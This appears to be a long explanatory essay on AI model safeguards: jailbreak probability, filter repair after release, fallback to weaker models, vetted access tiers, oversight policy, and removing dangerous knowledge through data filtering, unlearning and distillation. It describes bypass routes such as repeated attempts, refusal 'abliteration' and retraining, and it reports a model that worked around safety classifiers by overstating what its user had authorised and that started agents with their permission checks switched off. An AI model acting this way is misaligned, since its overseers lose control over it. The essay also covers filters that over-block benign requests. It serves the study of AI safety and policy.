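An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than the institute's experts, who have had special access. In a joint project on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some enforcement so that testers could examine individual parts of the system. But a novice may need only minutes to copy a working method once somebody publishes it, and a criminal group could keep trying for months after an official test ends.

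### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt to get past a filter succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a filter stops 99.9 percent of attempts, somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

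The lower two rows of this table use the rates at which Cunningham and colleagues' testers found high-risk vulnerabilities:

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 53,000 (first design) | 0.02% | 1.9% | 85% |
| 1 in 113,000 (exchange classifier) | 0.01% | 0.9% | 59% |

These are the chances of finding a method that works on most of the target questions. Getting one harmful answer should be easier. The testers' queries also included experiments and minor variations, so not every query was a serious attempt.

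Attempts to get past a filter, like attempts to get past a refusal, are not independent. Suppose one attacker in 1,000 knows a method that always works, and the other 999 have no chance. The average success rate per attempt is 0.1 percent, and a randomly chosen attacker who makes 1,000 attempts also has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be about 63 percent.

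Other attackers do better than the formula predicts because they learn from their failures. After the first success, *p* may rise close to 1, since the same method often works again. The formula is therefore most useful for showing that a small *p* gives little protection when *n* is very large.

Providers can lower *n* by closing accounts. Suppose *p* is 0.001 and the provider has a 5 percent chance of closing the account after each failed attempt. An attacker would then get about 20 attempts per account and have a 2 percent chance of succeeding before losing it. Getting back to 63 percent would take about 50 accounts.

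Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to obtain. If an account requires only a new email address, opening 50 may be a minor inconvenience. If each requires a verified identity or a new payment card, the attacker has to spend more and leaves more evidence.

### Updating filters after release

A provider can change a filter on its own servers for every user at once, whereas the Soviet Union sent engineers to Egypt to relax the afterburner limit on four MiG-25s. Users of a hosted model also can't keep using an old filter, the way miners kept using a driver that Nvidia had withdrawn. Providers of open-weight models lack this control because, as the UK AI Security Institute points out, users can switch off any separate filters.

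In principle, a provider could make a simple change within hours, such as lowering the score at which a classifier blocks a request, but the best-documented repair took longer. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

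Anthropic withdrew the model from all users and trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. This period included a joint review of the evidence, so it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic could have repaired the filter alone.

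Companies have since prepared to make repairs faster. Anthropic planned to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports and to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed an attack of the most severe kind. OpenAI has a similar rapid-response programme. The company reports that it also retests its safeguards against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, which helps prevent a new version from bringing back an old weakness.

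Correcting a filter's false alarms can take longer than closing a gap in it. Anthropic greatly reduced unnecessary biology blocks on 7 August, about two months after Fable 5's release. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), even everyday questions about symptoms or lab results could send users to the weaker model.

Frequent updates also make test results outdated. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the UK institute defeated them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour result therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed.

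### Narrow targets and records

A filter can concentrate on a few dangerous subjects, which leaves most users unaffected. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as making ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as breaking into a company's network to test its security. The classifiers block this too, because they can't tell whether the company has agreed to the test.
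- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share as a precaution.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, which the classifiers should allow.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin". If an attacker finds a small gap in the filter, the requests that get through will often be ones that were probably safe anyway. The margin works like a speed limit set well below the speed at which an engine fails, but honest programmers lose the most from it. By September, Anthropic had adjusted the boundary to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they still blocked requests more readily than Claude Opus 5's.

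Narrow filters don't catch misuse outside their subjects. The cyber classifiers don't cover ordinary fraud, for example, so Anthropic needs another safeguard for it. A provider also has to anticipate which subjects will be dangerous, or find out after someone has misused the model.

Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and stop successful attacks, although it acknowledges that this is a real drawback in its dealings with customers. When a provider discovers a new jailbreak technique, it can search recent conversations for other uses of it. A mechanic could tell from a MiG-25's ruined engines that the pilot had exceeded the speed limit, but a provider needs a record of the conversation to find a harmful answer afterward.

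People may disagree about whether an attack matters even when there are records of it. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from the model, and published screenshots as proof. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems.

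Anthropic has since proposed a scale for such cases. It scores a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The same model output can receive different scores at different times. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for added ability, because security scanners already detect the flaw.

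The Amazon researchers' bypass was minor by this standard. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the US government had at first considered the bypass serious enough to restrict the model. However, anyone with access to those models could repeat the comparison, which makes it better evidence than the company's opinion alone.

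### Filters on a model's own actions

Some newer filters look for misconduct by the model instead of misuse by the user. OpenAI's monitors for GPT-6 Astra check the model's written reasoning and actions, and automatically stop work that may be unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API just stops. OpenAI warned that this could interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

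A model can also try to get round a filter by itself. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with others in which it started other agents with their permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses. According to Anthropic, the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. Closing accounts would do little to prevent this, because the user may have asked for nothing forbidden.

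## Who gets the capped version and who can lift the cap

A filter is separate from the model, so a developer can run one model with strict filters for the public and looser ones for customers it trusts. Anthropic does this with its most capable model, and OpenAI has reserved its models' strongest hacking abilities for selected testers. The Soviet Union made a similar exception when it relaxed the afterburner limit for the MiG-25s in Egypt. A developer can also relax the limits for everyone, including its own staff, and American law does little to prevent this.

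### One model under two names

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It calls them "the same underlying model", and they almost certainly share weights. Anthropic described the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as "two configurations" of one model in their system card, and the software blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that that pair's weights were identical. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new pair has the same arrangement and that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

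Fable's filters block penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Mythos has filters too, but Anthropic designed them to support security and life-science work, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

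Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* that the two models cost the same. Tesla would unlock a battery for any owner who paid, whereas Anthropic considers who the customer is and what the work is for. The table combines Pogorelec's account with Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Route | Who can use it | Risky cyber and biology requests |
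|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 in most Claude apps | Subscribers | A weaker model answers |
| Fable 5.2 through the API | Software developers | A weaker model answers only if the developer has set this up |
| Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security | Enterprise customers | The model looks for flaws in code |
| Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme | Approved organisations | Looser filters allow more of the work |

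Claude Security restricts what the model is used for more than who can use it. It scans code for weaknesses, watches for new ones as the code changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. A company can therefore benefit from Mythos's skill at finding bugs without joining the verification programme, though it presumably cannot give the model any instruction it likes. The arrangement is safest when customers scan only their own code, because an attacker could use a list of flaws in someone else's.

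### Checking the customer

Fable's filters can't distinguish an honest penetration tester from a criminal. A verification programme lets Anthropic vet applicants before they start a conversation, so requests from those it approves are less likely to be harmful.

Suppose 10,000 people want help breaking into networks, and 100 of them are criminals. If vetting turns away 95 percent of the criminals and 20 percent of the honest applicants, it admits 5 criminals and 7,920 honest applicants. The share of criminals falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,600. But those five get a more helpful model than the public does, so the programme is worthwhile only if the good the honest users do with it outweighs the harm the criminals do.

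Vetting also creates accounts that are worth stealing. Anyone who gets an approved customer's login can use Mythos without defeating Fable's filters, and so can a dishonest employee of an approved organisation. The restriction therefore depends partly on how well customers protect their passwords and supervise their staff.

OpenAI also restricts access to its models' most dangerous abilities. On 1 September it announced that its Astra model had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It would release the model broadly but limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's comparison of cyber scores lists an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber, which suggests that OpenAI has a specialised version as well. OpenAI also varies access by account within the same model,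 which refuses more requests from risky accounts.

The boundary between restricted and public models can move quickly. Anthropic first gave a Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic said new filters made the public release possible, so the release depended on those filters working.

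### Sending requests to a weaker model

In most Claude apps, when Fable 5.2's filters flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 answers if it is biology. Anthropic may consider Opus 5 safe enough to answer the flagged biology requests but too good at hacking to answer the cybersecurity ones.

Fallback combines a cap on one model with the limited ability of another. The filter is a cap because it blocks answers Fable could have given. A weaker model answers instead, and an attacker who tricks it gets no more than that model can do. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 got its result from the fallback model. That is encouraging evidence about Fable's filters, but it also suggests that the fallback model was easier to trick, so Anthropic has to be confident that the weaker model's best help would do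 little harm.

Fallback gives honest users worse results. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, and paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards interfering with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. For the 5.2 pair, Anthropic reports a gap of 0.7 points on a scientific version of the test, where Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3. Because the tests are different, comparing the two gaps doesn't show how much the filters improved.

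In early trials, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with 60 percent fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40 percent fewer in biology. If nearly all the blocks were in those two subjects, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's must have been in cybersecurity. Deutscher describes the 55 percent as a fall in mistaken blocks, but Pogorelec describes it as a fall in all blocks, so some of the requests that now get through could be harmful. The figure is therefore good news only if the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, as Anthropic says they are.

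Users can also mistake a cap for a worse model. After Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July, many thought it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside testing company needed about a day to establish that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic has also used fallback for a third subject, help with building advanced language models. It changed this safeguard to send requests to an Opus model too, according to a revision of Fable 5's system card. Such a cap might slow the spread of dangerous AI, but it might also protect Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders would have trouble telling how much each motive counted.

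### Safeguards missing from one route

A safeguard on a developer's own website may not apply to people who use the same model another way. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that about 14 percent of the answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

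Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the website. If that is right, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. The safeguards may have been running on the website without helping much, or the errors may have had another cause, such as outdated information in the model.

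These safeguards were presumably meant to make answers more accurate, so they are only partly comparable to a filter on weapons. But Anthropic's explanation points to a real difficulty, because companies build their own apps on the developer interface, and a voter using one can't easily tell which of Anthropic's protections it includes.

Monitoring can also vary between routes. Anthropic stores Fable conversations for 30 days, and for businesses that can't accept this, it is preparing a system that will run automated safety checks on conversations stored on the customer's own computers. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. Filters that act during a conversation don't need stored records, so they can presumably still work for these customers, but Anthropic would find it harder to discover afterwards that a customer had got past them.

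### Use inside the company

A developer's staff can use its models before outsiders can, and with fewer filters. Anthropic has published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", which means its testers could switch them off. Earlier in 2026, the company used an unreleased model to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a harmless example of what staff can do with early access.

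Staff still work under some limits. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxes, blocking classifiers, reviews of code changes and protection of the weights among the company's internal controls. These mostly limit the model's conduct. The report also argues that a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use. This implies that the people with the most access also need protection from what the model might do unasked.

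Since December, Anthropic and OpenAI have been tightening limits on internal models for another reason. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US government approved to withstand quantum computers. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public.

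The two companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Withholding the findings alone would not be enough, because a model that found a weakness once could probably find it again for someone else.

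Anthropic had been more open about its earlier results. Its paper *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The researchers also found a better attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing them carried much less risk than publishing the December findings, which concern cryptography that people already depend on.

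These restrictions only need to hold until people replace the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, and their most critical systems sooner. Other organisations may take longer. The companies also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research, and that a rival's model would have none of their safeguards.

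The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies announced no pause and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports continuing the research, but it is a weaker reason to let every customer's model do the same work.

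### What stops a developer from lifting its own cap

The Soviet authorities paid for ruined engines, but an AI developer that loosens a filter pleases its customers, while strangers may suffer most of the harm. Anthropic was correcting a real fault when it loosened Fable 5's biology filters in August, but the same commercial pressure would also favour loosening them too far. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios described them as trying to reassure investors and governments at the same time.

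**Safety policies.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds of AI ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote the policy and can make the thresholds stricter or looser. The *Risk Report* records changes to those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, gives such policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it largely lets them choose the thresholds.

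A threshold is also open to interpretation. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had nevertheless not applied its threshold for automated research when it assessed Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did say in a stock-market filing dated 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

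Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biology threshold, and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low. But he complained that nobody outside the company could tell what test result would have met that biology threshold. The MiG-25's speed limit, by contrast, was a number marked in red on the Mach meter, which both the pilot and his commander could read.

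**Outside evaluators.** In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, under which it can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These agreements with the companies let outsiders report a problem but don't give them the power to stop a release. In METR's study of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

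On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) report.

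The main objection is that the companies will be policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal control is of little use if executives can ignore it. The reported terms cover how companies check their work but don't require them to keep any particular filter.

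The accord now has deadlines. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time of the signing that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

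**Bills before Congress.** Three major proposals were before Congress in early December, and none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand of developers:

- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
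- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for certain harms that their models cause unintentionally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Critics can object to the FRONTIER Act's lack of standards and to the SAFE AI Act's delay. Some people also oppose strict rules in general. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's legislative proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Approval before release would be effective against a developer that lifts its own cap only if it also covered later changes.

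The government has already used export control law to overrule a developer. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that the government's order of 12 June led Anthropic to suspend both models, so approved organisations lost access along with the public. Unlike the accord, the order had legal force. But export law controls who may receive a technology, so it is better suited to withdrawing a model than to setting how strict its filters are.

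## Removing the capability from the model

An export order can make a company withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some researchers therefore try to produce a model that lacks the dangerous ability, rather than one that has the ability but is capped. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train a finished model to unlearn it, or confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that they later delete. The evidence so far is strongest for leaving the material out, although a model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it.

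### Safeguards that a download leaves behind

A developer's filters, identity checks and account bans don't apply to a downloaded model. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when users must use an interface the developer monitors.

The refusals that come with a model's weights are easy to remove. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, tested 21 popular open-weight models and managed to tamper with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

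Most users don't have to do this work themselves. Thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions of advanced models are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Abliteration means finding the internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. One person can do this and upload the result for everyone else, much as websites shared Nvidia's withdrawn driver.

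### Filtering the training data

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training. In data filtering, the developer finds and removes dangerous material from the training text before the model learns from it. But a modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and having a large AI model read them all would be very expensive.

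In *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a quick search followed by a more careful one. They had an AI model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program searched every training document for these terms and cleared about 92 percent of the documents. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then sorted the rest into concerning material and ordinary biology. The whole process took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model.

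The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed every document that the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed about 8 percent of the main training text and 9 percent of the text for the final stage. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and cleared almost half of the flagged documents, so much of what the strict filter removed was probably harmless.

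For safety, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on related but less dangerous biology instead of on making weapons, using questions from a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when they could compare the answers, perhaps because they could rule out unlikely ones. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

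At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions.

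Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does well in tests doesn't always improve a filter. A large model that followed written rules was the best at recognising harmful documents in a preliminary test. But when they added it to their filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons questions. They suspect that the test was misleading because AI had written its documents, which differed from real training text. The only sure way to discover such a mistake is to train a model on the filtered data, which is expensive for a large model.

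A filter can also remove parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With the filter, a model with 1.8 billion weights needed 7,000 times as much training compute to learn medicine, according to the DAIR.AI academy's summary of the paper, but kept its abilities in related fields. This figure applies to training on the filtered text, and an attacker who has medical text could recover the knowledge with much less compute.

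Rathi and Radford also found that filtering reduced medical performance more in larger models. This is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than any they tested. The pattern may not hold for models trained on biological sequences, where developers already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this safeguard's resistance to tampering as untested and sets out to measure how much computing an attacker needs to restore the lost ability in models of different sizes.

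### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the documents about biological threats that had supplied the search terms. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. The best methods applied after training failed in less than a tenth of that. The password-locked models often recovered most of their hidden ability from a single example.

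The attack was small in absolute terms. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most to rent. The researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run many thousands.

They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP questions and documents reportedly cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. This is a reasonable argument that a lone amateur would struggle to get the material, but it is weaker for a government or a well-funded group, which could also publish the altered weights.

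It is also uncertain why the filtered models learned so slowly. They may have had to learn the material from the beginning, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives evidence, using the models from *Deep Ignorance*, that slow learning can have another cause. The effects of some sets of weights in a language model multiply, so two sets can be changed without changing the result, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Later training then starts from different numbers and may go faster or slower. The paper describes a quick change of this general kind that removed no knowledge and left the unfiltered model's answers the same, but made it recover more slowly than the strictly filtered model.

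The filtered models' chance-level scores suggest that they lack the knowledge. But slow retraining alone doesn't prove it, and an attacker who understands the effect might be able to speed up the retraining. The paper also shows mathematically that even perfect filtering doesn't determine how hard the missing material will be to learn later. Harmless text can teach a model much of what it needs for a harmful task.

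### Unlearning and distillation

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to repeat pre-training. One common method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make dangerous text less probable instead of more probable. The developer also trains on harmless text to limit the damage to other abilities. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material.

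Most unlearning is easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues protected models with circuit breaking, then trained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly became ineffective. A company could therefore remove it by accident while adapting a model to its own work. Training on the same articles had no effect on what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found the same weakness under ideal conditions, when they trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of further training could still bring the ability back. The imitation had changed the model's answers without erasing what produced the old ones, much like the "wrapper" Jain and colleagues found in small models.

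Lee and colleagues' remedy was distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). They used a teacher that had undergone unlearning and a student that started with random weights. The student learned the wanted abilities from the teacher's outputs but not the suppressed ones, because it never received the weights in which those remained. This made the unlearning much harder to reverse.

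Training a new student takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding random noise to a copy of the unlearned model and training that copy to imitate the original. The noise damages the hidden knowledge along with everything else, and the training restores only what the original still shows. Many developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, so they could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost. The evidence comes from small models, though, and O'Brien and colleagues note that these experiments went no further than 500 million weights and 500 steps of hostile training.

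Filtering and unlearning can also be combined. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the main training data, but occasionally used some of it during pre-training to push the model away from medical knowledge. They then trained the finished model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. To match an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights needed more than 20 times as much of this text after the combined treatment as after filtering alone. That could be a large obstacle for attackers who lack suitable text. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was meant to learn, although this trade-off improved as models grew.

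### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering forces a developer to choose one set of knowledge for everyone. If an approved laboratory needs a model that understands dangerous viruses, the developer has to train a second one. Researchers have tried to avoid the second training run by controlling where a model stores what it learns.

In gradient routing, for example, the developer reserves some of the model's weights before training begins. The algorithm can adjust the rest of the network as usual when the model trains on ordinary text, but adjusts only the reserved weights when it trains on virology. After training, the developer can set the reserved weights to zero and release what is left, while keeping the complete model for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* mentions this ability to produce two versions as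 an advantage over filtering.

Because Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share their weights, anyone who stole Fable's weights would also get all of Mythos's capabilities. If developers could remove dangerous knowledge from the public version's weights, that version could be safer to release or lose to theft, but they would still need to guard the full version.

The method depends on knowledge staying in the part of the model where the developer puts it. Virology shares a great deal with ordinary cell biology, so some of what the model needs for virology may end up in the part that everyone receives. The developer also has to label the dangerous text, which is as difficult as it is for filtering. As with unlearning, the public version has to withstand retraining, since weights set to zero can be trained again.

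### Testing models before releasing the weights

None of these methods is certain to work, so a developer that wants to release weights has to estimate what attackers could do with them. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight gpt-oss models for more safety testing, Transformer reports. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers then made the models as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They also trained it to solve hacking exercises.

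The altered models still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both subjects. The researchers also compared them with other open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capability available from such models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an existing open model scored about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI released the models in August.

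This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it assumes that somebody will remove them. It has two weaknesses. Attackers can keep the weights for years and use training methods that OpenAI didn't have in 2025. And if every developer argues that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

The French company Mistral took a different approach with Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion weights. It opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 but withheld the weights while cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities tested a version with fewer restrictions. It released the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). By then, three more weeks of reinforcement learning had made the model better at coding and cyber defence,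 so some of the outside testing may have covered a weaker version.

Mistral reports that the released version of Mistral Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure is useful to a business that runs the model unaltered, but it is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker can remove the refusals and keep the model's cyber skills. Mistral Large 4 solved 93 percent of the exercises in Cybench, a set of problems from security competitions.

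Mistral argues that defenders need this skill. On a test of reproducing and then fixing a real software flaw, its model scored 82 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. A hospital under attack could run Mistral's model without the risk of a provider blocking its requests, but the attacker could also run it without anyone's approval.

Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model of similar size, on 1 December. Its licence lets organisations alter and redistribute the model free of charge, subject to an acceptable use policy (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). That policy is a contract, and Amazon would struggle to enforce it against an anonymous user whose computer it can't monitor.

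Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, written before Ergo, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. It requires risk tests before every release, according to a safety report on an earlier model, Nova Premier (Amazon, 2025). The tests cover weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and automated AI research, and a model that crosses a threshold needs more safeguards or a pause. Ergo should therefore have gone through such tests, but the requirement doesn't show how Ergo performed or whether anyone tested it with hostile retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

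Open models as capable as Ergo also make the caps on closed models less effective. On a private software engineering test run by Amazon (2026), Ergo scored 65.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8, which handles the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, scored 40.8. Amazon designed the test, and it measures software engineering, not hacking. Still, an attacker who can download a model that programs better than Opus 4.8 has less reason to spend days trying to get past Fable's block.

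### Lost knowledge, rebuilt knowledge and search

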